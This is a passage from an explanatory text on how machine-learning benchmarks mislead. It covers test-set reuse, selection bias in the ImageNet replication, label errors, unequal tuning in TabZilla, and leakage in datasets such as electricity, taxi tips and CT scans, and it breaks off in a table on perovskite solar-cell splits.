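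The reason the new CIFAR-10 images are harder is unclear. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets about equally well. About 8% of the old test images nearly duplicate training images, but Recht and colleagues calculated that this explains only 0.6 points of a typical network's drop in accuracy.

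They could not rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount. Detecting it would require images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years, and they recommend that makers of future datasets set some aside. Kaggle hides its private test labels in much the same way, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in its competitions.

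### A bias in how the images were matched

The ImageNet drop depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues selected the images. They built three correctly labelled versions of the new test set from the same candidate images. The version in the table has an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average than on the old images. The drop was 3.2 points on the version with an average frequency of 0.85, and on the version with 0.93 the models did 2.1 points better than on the old images.

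Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the attempt to match selection frequencies had made the new images harder. They explain the error with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but on average they will land heads only half the time in the next ten flips.

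The Flickr candidates were like the fair coins, because they were on average less clear pictures of their class than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a selection. With only about ten workers per image, a candidate's high selection frequency was often due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 workers each. They measured average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the original study. Both figures rose, probably because the workers were better screened, but the old images now had the higher frequency.

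They then estimated how accurate the models would have been on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. This correction reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. The remaining 3.6 points could include adaptive overfitting, other differences between the images, and biases that the correction doesn't cover, such as some workers marking images more readily than others.

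The corrected slope was 1.01 ± 0.09. It tests adaptive overfitting better than the original slope because the correction removes most of the extra difficulty. Newer models kept essentially all their gains, although a loss of up to 8% of those gains is within the margin of error. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where two authors chose the images by hand.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

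Blum and Hardt had suggested that reuse does little harm because researchers respond only to clear improvements. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, added a second reason, using the same 66 ImageNet models. Two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that made mistakes independently would be both right or both wrong on a share

$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

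of the images. For these models that comes to 62% on average, but the real figure was 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

As with Baidu's nearly identical networks, picking the best of many models gains less when they share mistakes. If exactly one of two equally accurate models is right on 38% of 50,000 images, as would happen if they were independent, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is 0.28 percentage points. If that share is only 15%, the standard error is 0.17 points.

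Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models can be evaluated on the ImageNet validation set with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true value. They got 257,397 without accounting for similarity between models, and about four times as many when they accounted for it. These numbers apply to models chosen before anyone sees a score. For models chosen in response to scores, their proof gives an improvement only if all the models a researcher might have tried are similar enough.

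Recht, Schmidt and several of the same co-authors wrote the replication, the Kaggle study and this explanation. The reanalysis by Engstrom's group is a valuable check because the group shares no members with theirs.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Some labels in the old test sets are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets. They used a program to flag examples whose labels clashed with a trained model's predictions. Five workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged examples. ImageNet's validation set had 2,916 errors (5.8%)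 and CIFAR-10's test set had 54 (0.54%).

Removing or correcting these labels did not change the rankings of the models, but close comparisons are less reliable. The two best CIFAR-10 models in the replication were 0.3 points apart on the old test set. That is a difference of about 30 images, which is smaller than the 54 images with wrong labels. On ImageNet, the first and fourth models were about 200 images apart.

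Errors that affect both models equally cancel out, but Northcutt and colleagues found that some errors affect models unequally. Large networks reproduced systematic labelling mistakes more often than small ones, so on the mislabelled images they scored higher by the original labels and lower by the corrected ones. With corrected ImageNet labels, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. A company with noisier data than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong model.

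When annotators are unreliable, the best use of a labelling budget is to collect only one label per example, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about Moritz Hardt's research. This is presumably because the money saved pays for more examples. But more examples average out only random mistakes, and Northcutt and colleagues found mostly systematic ones.

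### Rankings and richer feedback

Hardt, a co-author of both the Ladder paper and the similarity study, published *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* as a book in 2026. According to the description on the website of the bookseller Agenda Bookshop, he concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, rather than the evaluation of any one of them. The replications fit this view well. PNASNet's score of 82.9% was a poor guide to its accuracy on new images, but it still ranked near the top.

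*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites later studies that found stable rankings under many other changes of data, but adds the condition that all the models were trained on the same data. Pretrained models from different companies usually don't meet this condition.

Rankings may also be less reliable when a benchmark reports many scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that rate each model on several criteria and let users choose the weights. When each model gets one score, a developer who responds only to new records learns little about the test set. But when there are several scores, a model that is mediocre overall may still be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions give useful feedback. Allouah and Duchi proved that the test set needs to grow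 only with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but with $\sqrt{k}$ if the number of criteria grows in proportion to $\ln k$. For a million submissions, $\ln k$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, using a majority vote much like Blum and Hardt's. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. OpenML's server returns about a dozen measures for each run, but these overlap heavily, so they probably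 count as far fewer separate criteria.

### What carries over to small tables

Vanschoren and colleagues wrote in 2025 that repeatedly reusing datasets might lead to adaptive overfitting, but that they were "not aware of any documented case". This is weak reassurance for tabular data, because documenting a case requires new rows from the same source. OpenML's Task 1, for example, would require new annealing records comparable to those from 1990. A possible case outside tabular data is the Stanford tagger, whose small lead Gorman and Bedrick attributed to the standard split.

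The image results support the view that large gains on a heavily used benchmark are usually real. They are much weaker evidence about small gains on small tabular datasets, mainly because of sample size. If the 5,745 runs on the 898-row task are treated as predictions fixed in advance for a single test set, the bound from the Kaggle discussion guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that all the accuracies are within 8.3 points of their true values. For the same number of runs on ImageNet's 50,000 images, the bound would be 1.1 points. Actual errors are typically much smaller than these bounds, but ordinary sampling error is also about 7.5 times as large on the 898-row task.

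Tabular datasets may also lack other protections against overfitting. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that having many classes makes overfitting harder, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes while many tabular datasets have two. They also leave open whether models for other kinds of data are as similar to one another as image networks are. Anyone could check this for tabular data with the predictions stored on OpenML.

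A suite reduces the problem, because luck on one table counts for little in an average over 72. Even so, two suites can rank methods differently when nobody has overfitted anything. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, models a method's score on a dataset as its true average plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If two methods' true averages differ by $\Delta$, a suite of $N$ datasets puts the better one first with probability

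$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}\right),$$

and two independent suites disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. For 72 datasets and a difference of one fifth of $\sigma$, they disagree 20% of the time. For one tenth of $\sigma$, it is 40%. If a method narrowly leads on OpenML-CC18 and then loses on a new collection of tables, chance may therefore be explanation enough.

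## TabZilla: the same splits with different tuning

A narrow lead on a benchmark suite may be luck, but even a wide lead may come from tuning one method more thoroughly than another, which fixed test rows don't prevent. Other researchers later repeated part of TabZilla, a benchmark built from OpenML tasks, with the same training and test rows but more tuning, and their results show how large the effect can be.

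Many researchers think boosted trees are the best methods for tables. These methods add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Others had published neural networks that seemed to do better. TabZilla's makers, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), took up this old dispute in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* They compared 19 methods on 176 classification datasets (a later critique gives the number as 196). The methods were three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), 11 neural networks and five simpler methods.

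TabZilla used the ten folds that OpenML provides for each dataset. For tuning, it set aside part of each training fold as a single validation set. It tested each method with up to 30 settings per fold, the defaults and 29 random ones, within ten hours. The test score came from the setting with the best validation score.

No method was best on every dataset. On the 104 datasets where 18 methods produced complete results, CatBoost had the best average rank, at only 5.06, and nearly every method came first on one dataset and last on another. On about a third of all the datasets, tuning CatBoost made more difference than choosing between the best boosted tree and the best network with default settings. McElfresh and colleagues concluded that the dispute between boosted trees and networks was overemphasised. They also reported that boosted trees had an advantage on large tables and on tables with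 irregular columns, such as columns with a few extreme values.

TabZilla published 36 of its datasets as a "hard" suite. A dataset qualified if simple methods did clearly worse than the best method, if few methods came close to the best, or if boosted trees did badly.

### Unequal tuning within one study

TabZilla gave every method 30 settings, but the methods differ so much in speed that neither equal trials nor equal time is a neutral rule. Per 1,000 rows, XGBoost trained in 0.9 seconds on average, and a neural network called ResNet took 16. With equal time, XGBoost could have tried about 17 times as many settings as ResNet.

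McElfresh and colleagues also ranked each method with its default settings as a separate entry. Tuned ResNet had an average rank of 11.51, ahead of default XGBoost at 12.02 but behind tuned XGBoost at 10.77. Researchers who tuned their own network but ran XGBoost with default settings could therefore report a win on these fixed splits that equal tuning would reverse.

In an extra experiment on the 36 hard datasets, McElfresh and colleagues gave three boosted-tree programs and random forests 100 tuning trials, using a search method that learns from earlier trials. LightGBM's average rank improved from 11.94 to 7.38. No neural network got extra trials, including ResNet, which had been just behind LightGBM at 12.20, because this would have required too much computation.

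### The re-examination

Tschalzev and colleagues gave both sides more tuning. They kept the 36 datasets and their training and test rows, and trained XGBoost and a simple neural network, among other models, with 100 trials per fold and no time limit. On four demanding datasets they reduced this to 20 trials. They chose settings once with TabZilla's holdout and once with five inner folds, and added their results to the original ones:

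| Method | Tuning | Average rank | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | original, up to 30 trials, holdout | 10.79 | 0.96 |
| Simple network | 100 trials, holdout | 6.09 | 0.40 |
| Simple network | 100 trials, five inner folds | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost | original, up to 30 trials, holdout | 5.56 | 0.39 |
| XGBoost | 100 trials, holdout | 4.13 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | 100 trials, five inner folds | 1.77 | 0.34 |

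With five inner folds, the simple network ranked above every original TabZilla entry, including CatBoost at 5.84. XGBoost remained slightly ahead on average, but most of the gap was gone.

However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Tschalzev and colleagues write that they did not change the models, but their appendix describes a different range of settings for the network, rescaled numeric columns and a learned representation of categories. The improvement from 10.79 to 6.09 therefore isn't due only to the number of trials. Rescaling alone probably explains little of it, since McElfresh and colleagues tried the same kind of rescaling on one of their simple networks and its average rank got slightly worse.

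The averages also seem to cover different datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues published five-fold results for only 31 of the 36 datasets, leaving out four that would have taken too long and one that every model had already solved. The averages in the table match their individual results only if the holdout rows cover all 36 datasets and the five-fold rows cover 31. The conclusion still holds, but checking it requires recalculating the averages on the 31 datasets with both results, where the network's average log loss falls from 0.405 to 0.342 and XGBoost's from 0.367 to 0.345.

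### How a small validation set picks the wrong settings

Five inner folds make the choice of settings less dependent on luck. Suppose a method has 30 possible settings. One would get 83% of new cases right, and the other 29 would get 80%. The researcher has 500 training rows and can either hold out 100 for validation or use five inner folds, which use every row for validation once. Each model trains on 400 rows either way.

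On 100 validation rows, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. Part of that luck is common to all the settings, because they share the same hard rows, and it doesn't affect the choice. Assume that the rest moves each setting independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 500 rows this shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt5$, to 1.3 points, if the folds are treated as independent. With normally distributed luck, the results are:

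| | Holdout of 100 rows | Five folds, 500 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the 83% setting | 18% | 58% |
| Average validation accuracy of the chosen setting | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| Average true accuracy of the chosen setting | 80.5% | 81.7% |

With the holdout, the researcher usually misses the best setting and sees a validation accuracy about 6 points too high. A separate test set would show the true accuracy of 80.5%, but it wouldn't recover the better setting. The test score accurately measures a poorly chosen model, so a method can look worse than it is even on fixed splits.

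Test rows give this protection only if the researcher keeps them out of the search. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared repeated tuning on validation data with tuning on test data, and found that tuning on test data caused significant overfitting on every benchmark it examined.

Cawley and Talbot showed the underlying problem long before TabZilla, in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 rows and tuned a classifier on each by four-fold cross-validation. The cross-validation error kept falling as the search continued, but after 30 to 40 steps the average error on new data began to rise. In another experiment on artificial data, settings chosen with a validation set of 256 rows were much closer to the best ones than settings chosen with 64 rows.

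They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one parameter for how quickly the influence of a training row fades with distance, and the flexible version has one such parameter for every column. Since the flexible version can match the simple one by using the same value for every column, its best possible settings are at least as good. Yet the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most datasets, while the flexible version did so on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training rows and 13 columns, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

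Cawley and Talbot found that such effects were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They concluded that researchers should compare algorithms together with their tuning procedures, rather than algorithms alone. By that standard, TabZilla's ranking of XGBoost applies to XGBoost tuned with 30 trials and a holdout set, and may not hold for XGBoost tuned with 100 trials and five-fold cross-validation.

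More searching on a holdout doesn't necessarily make the final model worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes a study in which a search guided by earlier results overfitted the validation data more than random search did, but still found models that did slightly better on the test data. The study also found less overfitting with ten-fold cross-validation than with a holdout.

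### Better settings or five models instead of one

The five-fold version has another advantage that has nothing to do with choosing settings. Tschalzev and colleagues kept all five models trained on the inner folds and averaged their predictions, whereas the holdout version uses a single model. If model $j$ of $m$ gives the true class probability $p_j$, then

$$-\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\right)\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(-\ln p_j\right).$$

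The log loss of the averaged prediction is thus never higher than the models' average log loss, and it is lower whenever the models disagree, even if tuning has found no better settings. If two models give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log losses average 0.65, but the averaged prediction of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51.

The study also tested TabM, a recent neural network that already combines 32 predictions internally and so should gain less from averaging five models. On the 31 datasets, the median reduction in log loss from switching to five folds was 0.018 for the simple network, 0.009 for XGBoost and 0.006 for TabM. Averaging therefore probably explains much of the simple network's gain, although TabM may also be less sensitive to its settings. Separating the two effects would require training five models with the settings chosen on the holdout and averaging their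 predictions. *TabArena* (2025), a later benchmark, also found that both the validation method and combining models affect the results.

The distinction matters for the claim that holdout validation made TabZilla's networks look bad, because averaging five models would have produced part of the improvement even with perfectly chosen settings. It may not matter to a practitioner, since anyone can do the averaging and it takes little compute on small tables.

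### The dataset properties that stopped mattering

Tschalzev and colleagues also repeated TabZilla's analysis of when each family does well. The table gives the correlation of four dataset properties with the lead of the best boosted tree over the best network, so a positive number means that a higher value favours trees:

| Property | All TabZilla datasets | 36 datasets, original tuning | 36 datasets, 100 trials, holdout | 36 datasets, 100 trials, five folds |
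|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows (log) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Rows per column | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Typical correlation of a column with the target (log) | −0.41 | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Share of the rarest class (log) | −0.35 | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The correlations behind the original explanations largely disappear with better tuning. With only 36 datasets, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.33, so the new figure of 0.22 for the number of rows doesn't rule out the earlier 0.42. But chance in the sample of datasets can hardly explain the change from −0.90 to −0.16. TabZilla's networks may have failed on certain kinds of tables because 30 trials and a holdout were not enough to tune them there. If so, the old correlations reflected the tuning more than the networks.

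How the 36 datasets were chosen may also have contributed. McElfresh and colleagues selected them for large differences between methods, and some of those differences must have come from bad luck in tuning, which would not recur in a second round. One dataset qualified because boosted trees did badly on it, but after more tuning XGBoost and LightGBM solved it perfectly, as the networks did. Nobody has repeated the analysis with better tuning on the other 140 datasets, so trees could still have a real advantage on the large tables among them.

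The re-examination supports TabZilla's broader advice that tuning can matter more than the choice between trees and networks. Boosted trees still have a small lead on average.

### Weak baselines in later papers

McElfresh and colleagues published the results of all 538,650 models they had trained, so Tschalzev and colleagues could compare old and new results fold by fold. Other researchers could also test a new method on the same splits and copy its competitors' scores, which saved them a great deal of computing.

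Tschalzev and colleagues list five papers from 2024 that compared their methods only with these published results. Since a simple network could beat all the original entries without any new idea, beating them is weak evidence for a new method. The five methods may still be good, but showing that would require comparisons with better-tuned competitors.

*TabFlex* (2025) also took most of its baseline results directly from TabZilla, and noted that the original experiments had run on an older graphics processor, which might cause slight variations in performance. The limit of 30 trials probably put the copied baselines at a greater disadvantage than the older processor did. Other researchers still run new experiments on the 36 datasets. *TabTune* (2025), for example, ranks pretrained models on them.

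Pretrained models add another kind of unequal effort. They are first trained on many other tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. According to *FTFM* (2026), it is hard to tell from benchmark scores whether one such model beats another because of its design, since the models also differ in pretraining data, training budget, preprocessing and the way they combine predictions. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), the new models were trained on 6.4 billion rows, while the published reference models were trained on an estimated 40 billion to more than 100 billion. The paper gives this difference as one reason for the performance gap between them.

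### Choices that the split leaves open

TabZilla and the re-examination used the same test rows but differed in almost everything else:

| Choice | TabZilla | Re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Range of settings | its own | different ranges, mostly from other papers |
| Number of trials | up to 30, at random | usually 100, 80 of them guided by earlier results |
| Time limit | ten hours per method and fold | none |
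| Hardware for networks | older graphics processor | several newer ones |
| Preprocessing | missing values filled in | numeric columns also rescaled for networks |
| Validation | one holdout | one holdout or five folds |
| Final prediction | one model | one model or the average of five |

Authors also choose which baselines to include, and whether to run them again or copy their scores.

Preprocessing can matter as much as tuning. TabZilla's "guillermo" dataset has more than 4,000 columns. When Tschalzev and colleagues kept only the 200 most useful to LightGBM, the simple network's AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.911, while LightGBM's stayed at 0.915. They also tested a dataset of taxi rides from another benchmark, where the model must predict the tip. After removing a column that gave away the answer, they added one for the ride's duration, calculated from its start and end times. Adding it raised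 the share of the variation in tips that LightGBM explained from 20% to 62%. The simple network's share rose from 22% to 57%, so LightGBM moved ahead.

### A default task with seven elements

As a remedy, Tschalzev and colleagues propose that OpenML attach a recommended default task to each original dataset. It would specify seven things:

1. the target
2. the preprocessing
3. the training and test splits
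4. the validation procedure for choosing settings
5. the evaluation measure
6. any processing of the predictions afterwards
7. the score of a strong baseline

An ordinary OpenML task already fixes the target, the splits and usually a measure. For the baseline, Tschalzev and colleagues suggest LightGBM with 100 trials, five inner folds, no time limit and an established AutoML system's range of settings. They would start with the datasets of the AutoML Benchmark and mark approved tasks as verified.

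There are good reasons to leave validation to the researcher. Someone who invents a better way of choosing settings can't demonstrate it if the task prescribes the old one. The right procedure also depends on the data. Very small tables may need more than one round of five folds, while on four of the TabZilla datasets even one round took too much computation for Tschalzev and colleagues. With ten outer folds, 100 trials and five inner folds, a single method must be trained 5,000 times per dataset, compared with at most 300 times in TabZilla. A method that needs no validation rows would also lose that advantage if it had to set some aside.

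Tschalzev and colleagues accept this argument. They say validation should remain flexible, and their default task would be a reference that researchers could criticise, revise or replace. This compromise is sensible because most papers don't study validation and would benefit from a good default, while the others could explain why they depart from it. But a voluntary default can't make comparisons fair by itself. Authors could still tune their own method for a month and copy the baseline's score, so they would also need to report how many trials and how much time each method received.

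The published baseline score may be the most useful of the seven elements, because every later paper could reuse one careful run. But a single baseline is not strong on every dataset. Tschalzev and colleagues expect LightGBM to be rarely far from the best performance. In their results on a dataset of chess endgames, however, its log loss with five folds was 0.227, compared with 0.073 for the simple network and 0.012 for TabM. A new method with a log loss of 0.1 would have less than half the loss of the proposed baseline and still do worse than the simple network.

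## The electricity dataset and others like it: leakage inside fixed splits

Better tuning doesn't help if the split leaks, and when a benchmark fixes such a split, the leak affects everyone who uses it. OpenML's Task 219, for example, divides the rows of "electricity", a time-ordered dataset in OpenML100 and OpenML-CC18, into ten random folds.

According to *electricity*, the dataset's description on OpenML (Harries, Gama and Bifet, 2014), the data come from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia, and run from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. Each of the 45,312 rows covers half an hour. The model must predict whether the price is up or down relative to its average over the last 24 hours (OpenML, 2014). The price and the average will usually change little in half an hour, so consecutive rows will usually have the same label.

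### Copying the label of the neighbouring row

Take a simplified version with two equally common labels. Each row has the same label as the row before it with probability 0.95, and no column except the time says anything about the label. Two rows that are $d$ steps apart then have the same label with probability

$$P_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.9^{d}\right).$$

This is 95% for adjacent rows, 67% for rows ten steps apart and 50.3% for rows 48 steps apart (a day in the real table).

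With ten random folds, each neighbour of a test row has about a one in ten chance of being in the same fold. Both neighbours are in that fold only about 1% of the time, so about 99% of test rows have an adjacent row in the training data. A program that copies the label of the nearest training row is therefore right about 95% of the time, without any model of the electricity market.

If the split is instead made by time, with the first 90% of the rows for training and the last 10% for testing, the program can only copy the last training label, which is soon out of date. On average, it would get only four or five more of the 4,531 test rows right than a coin toss would. Both tests use the same data and program, but only the time-based one shows that the program can't forecast.

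### Forecasting prices or filling gaps

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) count electricity among the datasets that leak. They report that retrieval models, which look up similar training rows before making a prediction, can get close to 100% accuracy on random splits. A model forecasting prices in practice would have no training rows from after the hour it predicts.

Tschalzev and colleagues accept that the rows are related but argue that a random split can still pose a meaningful task, which is to fill in missing values in a time series. For that purpose, using the neighbouring rows is legitimate. The problem they see is how benchmarks store the date, as an ordinary number. Boosted trees can cut such a column into many short intervals and learn a separate answer for each, which is harder for neural networks. When they treated the date as a category instead, the difference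 between the two types of model almost disappeared:

| Model | AUC with the date as a number | AUC with the date as a category |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| XGBoost | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Simple network | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| TabM | 0.963 | 0.993 |

In the simplified version, a program that looks at both neighbours of a row has an AUC of 0.993 on the rows where both are in the training data. This matches the real figure only by coincidence, but the result shows that a program can reach such a score without modelling the market.

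The two groups disagree about the purpose of the task, not about the data. Rubachev and colleagues' view fits more real uses, because many people want to forecast prices and few need to fill in scattered half-hours in an old price record. Tschalzev and colleagues also concede that the task may be too trivial, since all their models do so well on it. On either view, Task 219 is a poor test of whether trees are better than networks.

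### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. They distinguish eight types in three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separated | No test set | scoring a model on its own training rows |
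| | Joint preprocessing | using test rows to fill in missing values |
| | Joint choice of columns | picking the most promising columns from the whole table |
| | Duplicates | the same row in the training and test data |
| Illegitimate columns | A column that gives the answer away | predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs against it |
| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | training on rows from after the test period |
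| | Dependence between training and test rows | images of one patient in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test |

A shared task with a fixed split rules out the first type. The second and third depend on what each participant does with the training and test rows. The other five are properties of the table or the split, so any that occur are introduced by the task's creator and affect every participant. Earlier authors did not count sampling bias as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes scores too high.

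They found 22 review papers that report such errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a list by the same two researchers, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. These totals do not show how common leakage is, because the reviews are not a random sample of science. The rate varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 studies in one on brain imaging to 156 of 171 in one on law. Most reviewers also read the studies' papers but not their code, so they probably missed some errors.

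In seven of the 22 original reviews, problems arose even though the field used standard datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan say this was often because nobody had fixed the split and the measure. Fixing both would therefore have prevented some of the errors they surveyed, though it makes others permanent.

To find out how much leakage can change a conclusion, they examined research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested a model on separate data and had published their complete code and data. Four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset with values already filled in, and one had used columns that stood in for the target. With the errors corrected, the complex models were no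 better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

The errors also raised logistic regression's scores, but by less, because complex models can fit spurious patterns more closely. According to Princeton University, nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the papers alone.

### The leaks in 100 benchmark datasets

Rubachev and colleagues looked for such problems in 100 datasets from well-known benchmarks of tabular data, including TabZilla and the one by Grinsztajn and colleagues. They found leaks in 11. Their comments on each dataset suggest the following grouping, although some datasets would fit in more than one row:

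| How the answer gets through | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Columns | SGEMM_GPU_kernel_performance, sulfur, visualizing_soil |
| Duplicate rows | compass |
| Groups of related rows | artificial-characters, eye_movements, Facebook Comments Volume, Gesture Phase |
| Time | Bike_Sharing_Demand, electricity, Shifts Weather |

Gesture Phase, for example, contains measurements from seven videos of three people. A random split puts moments from the same video in both the training and test sets. In eye_movements, some models can predict the target perfectly from the number of the assignment a participant was working on.

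Another 53 datasets had no such defects but contained data collected over time, so Rubachev and colleagues would prefer to split them by date. Only 15 of the 53 include the dates. In TabZilla's hard suite, 12 datasets would need a time-based split, but none allows one. Rubachev and colleagues judged only that the data in the 53 datasets might change over time, so random splits may not be seriously misleading for all of them.

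### Columns that contain the answer

Tschalzev and colleagues found three more datasets with leaking columns in the Grinsztajn benchmark, bringing the total to six out of 45. In the taxi dataset, the target was the tip, and the inputs included the total amount paid, which includes the tip. In the dataset of rented houses in Brazil, the target was the total cost, and the inputs included the rent, the property tax and the fire insurance. The sulfur dataset has two related targets, and one of them was among the inputs. SGEMM records how long a graphics processor takes to multiply two matrices, and its inputs included three of the four measured times. The soil dataset had the wrong column as its target.

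The next table gives the share of the variation in the target that each model explained ($R^2$) before and after the repair:

| Dataset | LightGBM | XGBoost | Simple network | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi tips | 0.570 → 0.202 | 0.534 → 0.204 | 0.508 → 0.219 | 0.550 → 0.226 |
| Sulfur | 0.841 → 0.564 | 0.884 → 0.594 | 0.791 → 0.504 | 0.795 → 0.596 |
| Soil | 1.000 → 0.968 | 1.000 → 0.968 | 1.000 → 0.895 | 1.000 → 0.922 |
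| SGEMM | 1.000 → 0.012 | 1.000 → 0.012 | 0.999 → 0.012 | 1.000 → 0.012 |
| Brazilian houses | 0.993 → 0.831 | 0.994 → 0.836 | 0.997 → 0.833 | 0.997 → 0.835 |

LightGBM fell from first to last place on the taxi data. XGBoost lost a clear lead on the sulfur data, and the two networks lost a small lead on the Brazilian houses data. The leaks did not consistently favour one type of model, so a reader can't correct for them by marking down trees or networks.

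The soil results may still be wrong, because Tschalzev and colleagues suspect that the dataset has other problems. After SGEMM is repaired, its remaining columns contain almost no information about the target. In the sixth dataset, on hospital charges, every remaining column was part of the target, so no inputs were left.

Tschalzev and colleagues advise researchers to be suspicious when every model scores almost perfectly. This check would have exposed the leaks in the soil, SGEMM and housing data, but not the one in the taxi data. No model explained more than 57% of the variation in taxi tips, which looks like an ordinary result for a difficult problem. Finding that leak required reading the column names and knowing what a taxi receipt contains.

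### Slices of the same patient

Leaks through groups are harder to see, because every column may be legitimate and every row may be different. In *CTSCAN*, Ivchenko (2026) measured the effect of one such leak in medical imaging. A chest CT scan consists of many parallel slices, and the task was to mark areas of diseased lung or fluid in each. The data contained 10,423 slices from 89 patients. The original code pooled the slices and split them at random, so all 89 patients had slices in both the training and test sets.

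Ivchenko then trained the same network with the patients kept apart, using 70 for training, 9 for validation and 10 for testing. The score was the Dice coefficient, which compares the area $A$ that the model marked with the correct area $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the areas don't overlap. The results, averaged over three training runs, were:

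| Network | Slices mixed | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| FPN | 0.667 | 0.207 |
| U-Net | 0.710 | 0.247 |

Changing the training method moved the scores by at most 0.03, far less than changing the split. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there are only ten test patients, and repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't show how much the score would vary with ten others. The networks could also have been tuned better. A more carefully tuned one reached 0.349 with separate patients, compared with 0.681 for a tuned network on mixed slices. That difference is still large enough to change the conclusion about whether the method works on new patients.

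U-Net outperformed FPN on both splits, so someone choosing only between these two networks would have made the same choice using the leaking benchmark.

### Solar cells from the same laboratory

A leak can also change the ranking of models. Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, studied an archive of experimental solar cells made with perovskites, a class of crystals. The models must predict a cell's efficiency, the percentage of light energy it turns into electricity, from its materials and how it was made. After cleaning, the archive contained 23,620 cells, 62.3% of which shared a recorded recipe with at least one other cell. Most of these cells belong to a series that one team made together and reported in one publication.

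Han and Zhou first wrote a lookup program that involves no learning. For each test cell, it finds the training cells with the same recipe and predicts their median efficiency, or the median of all training cells if none match. On the random splits used for the best published model, the program had a mean absolute error of 2.934 percentage points, compared with 2.936 for the published model.

They then compared thirteen models on five kinds of split, each of which keeps different cells together:

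| Split | Test cells with a duplicate in training | With cells from the same publication in training | With cells from the same institution in training | Error of the lookup table | Error of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.9% | 95.8% | 99.8% | 2.64 | 1.97 (LightGBM) |
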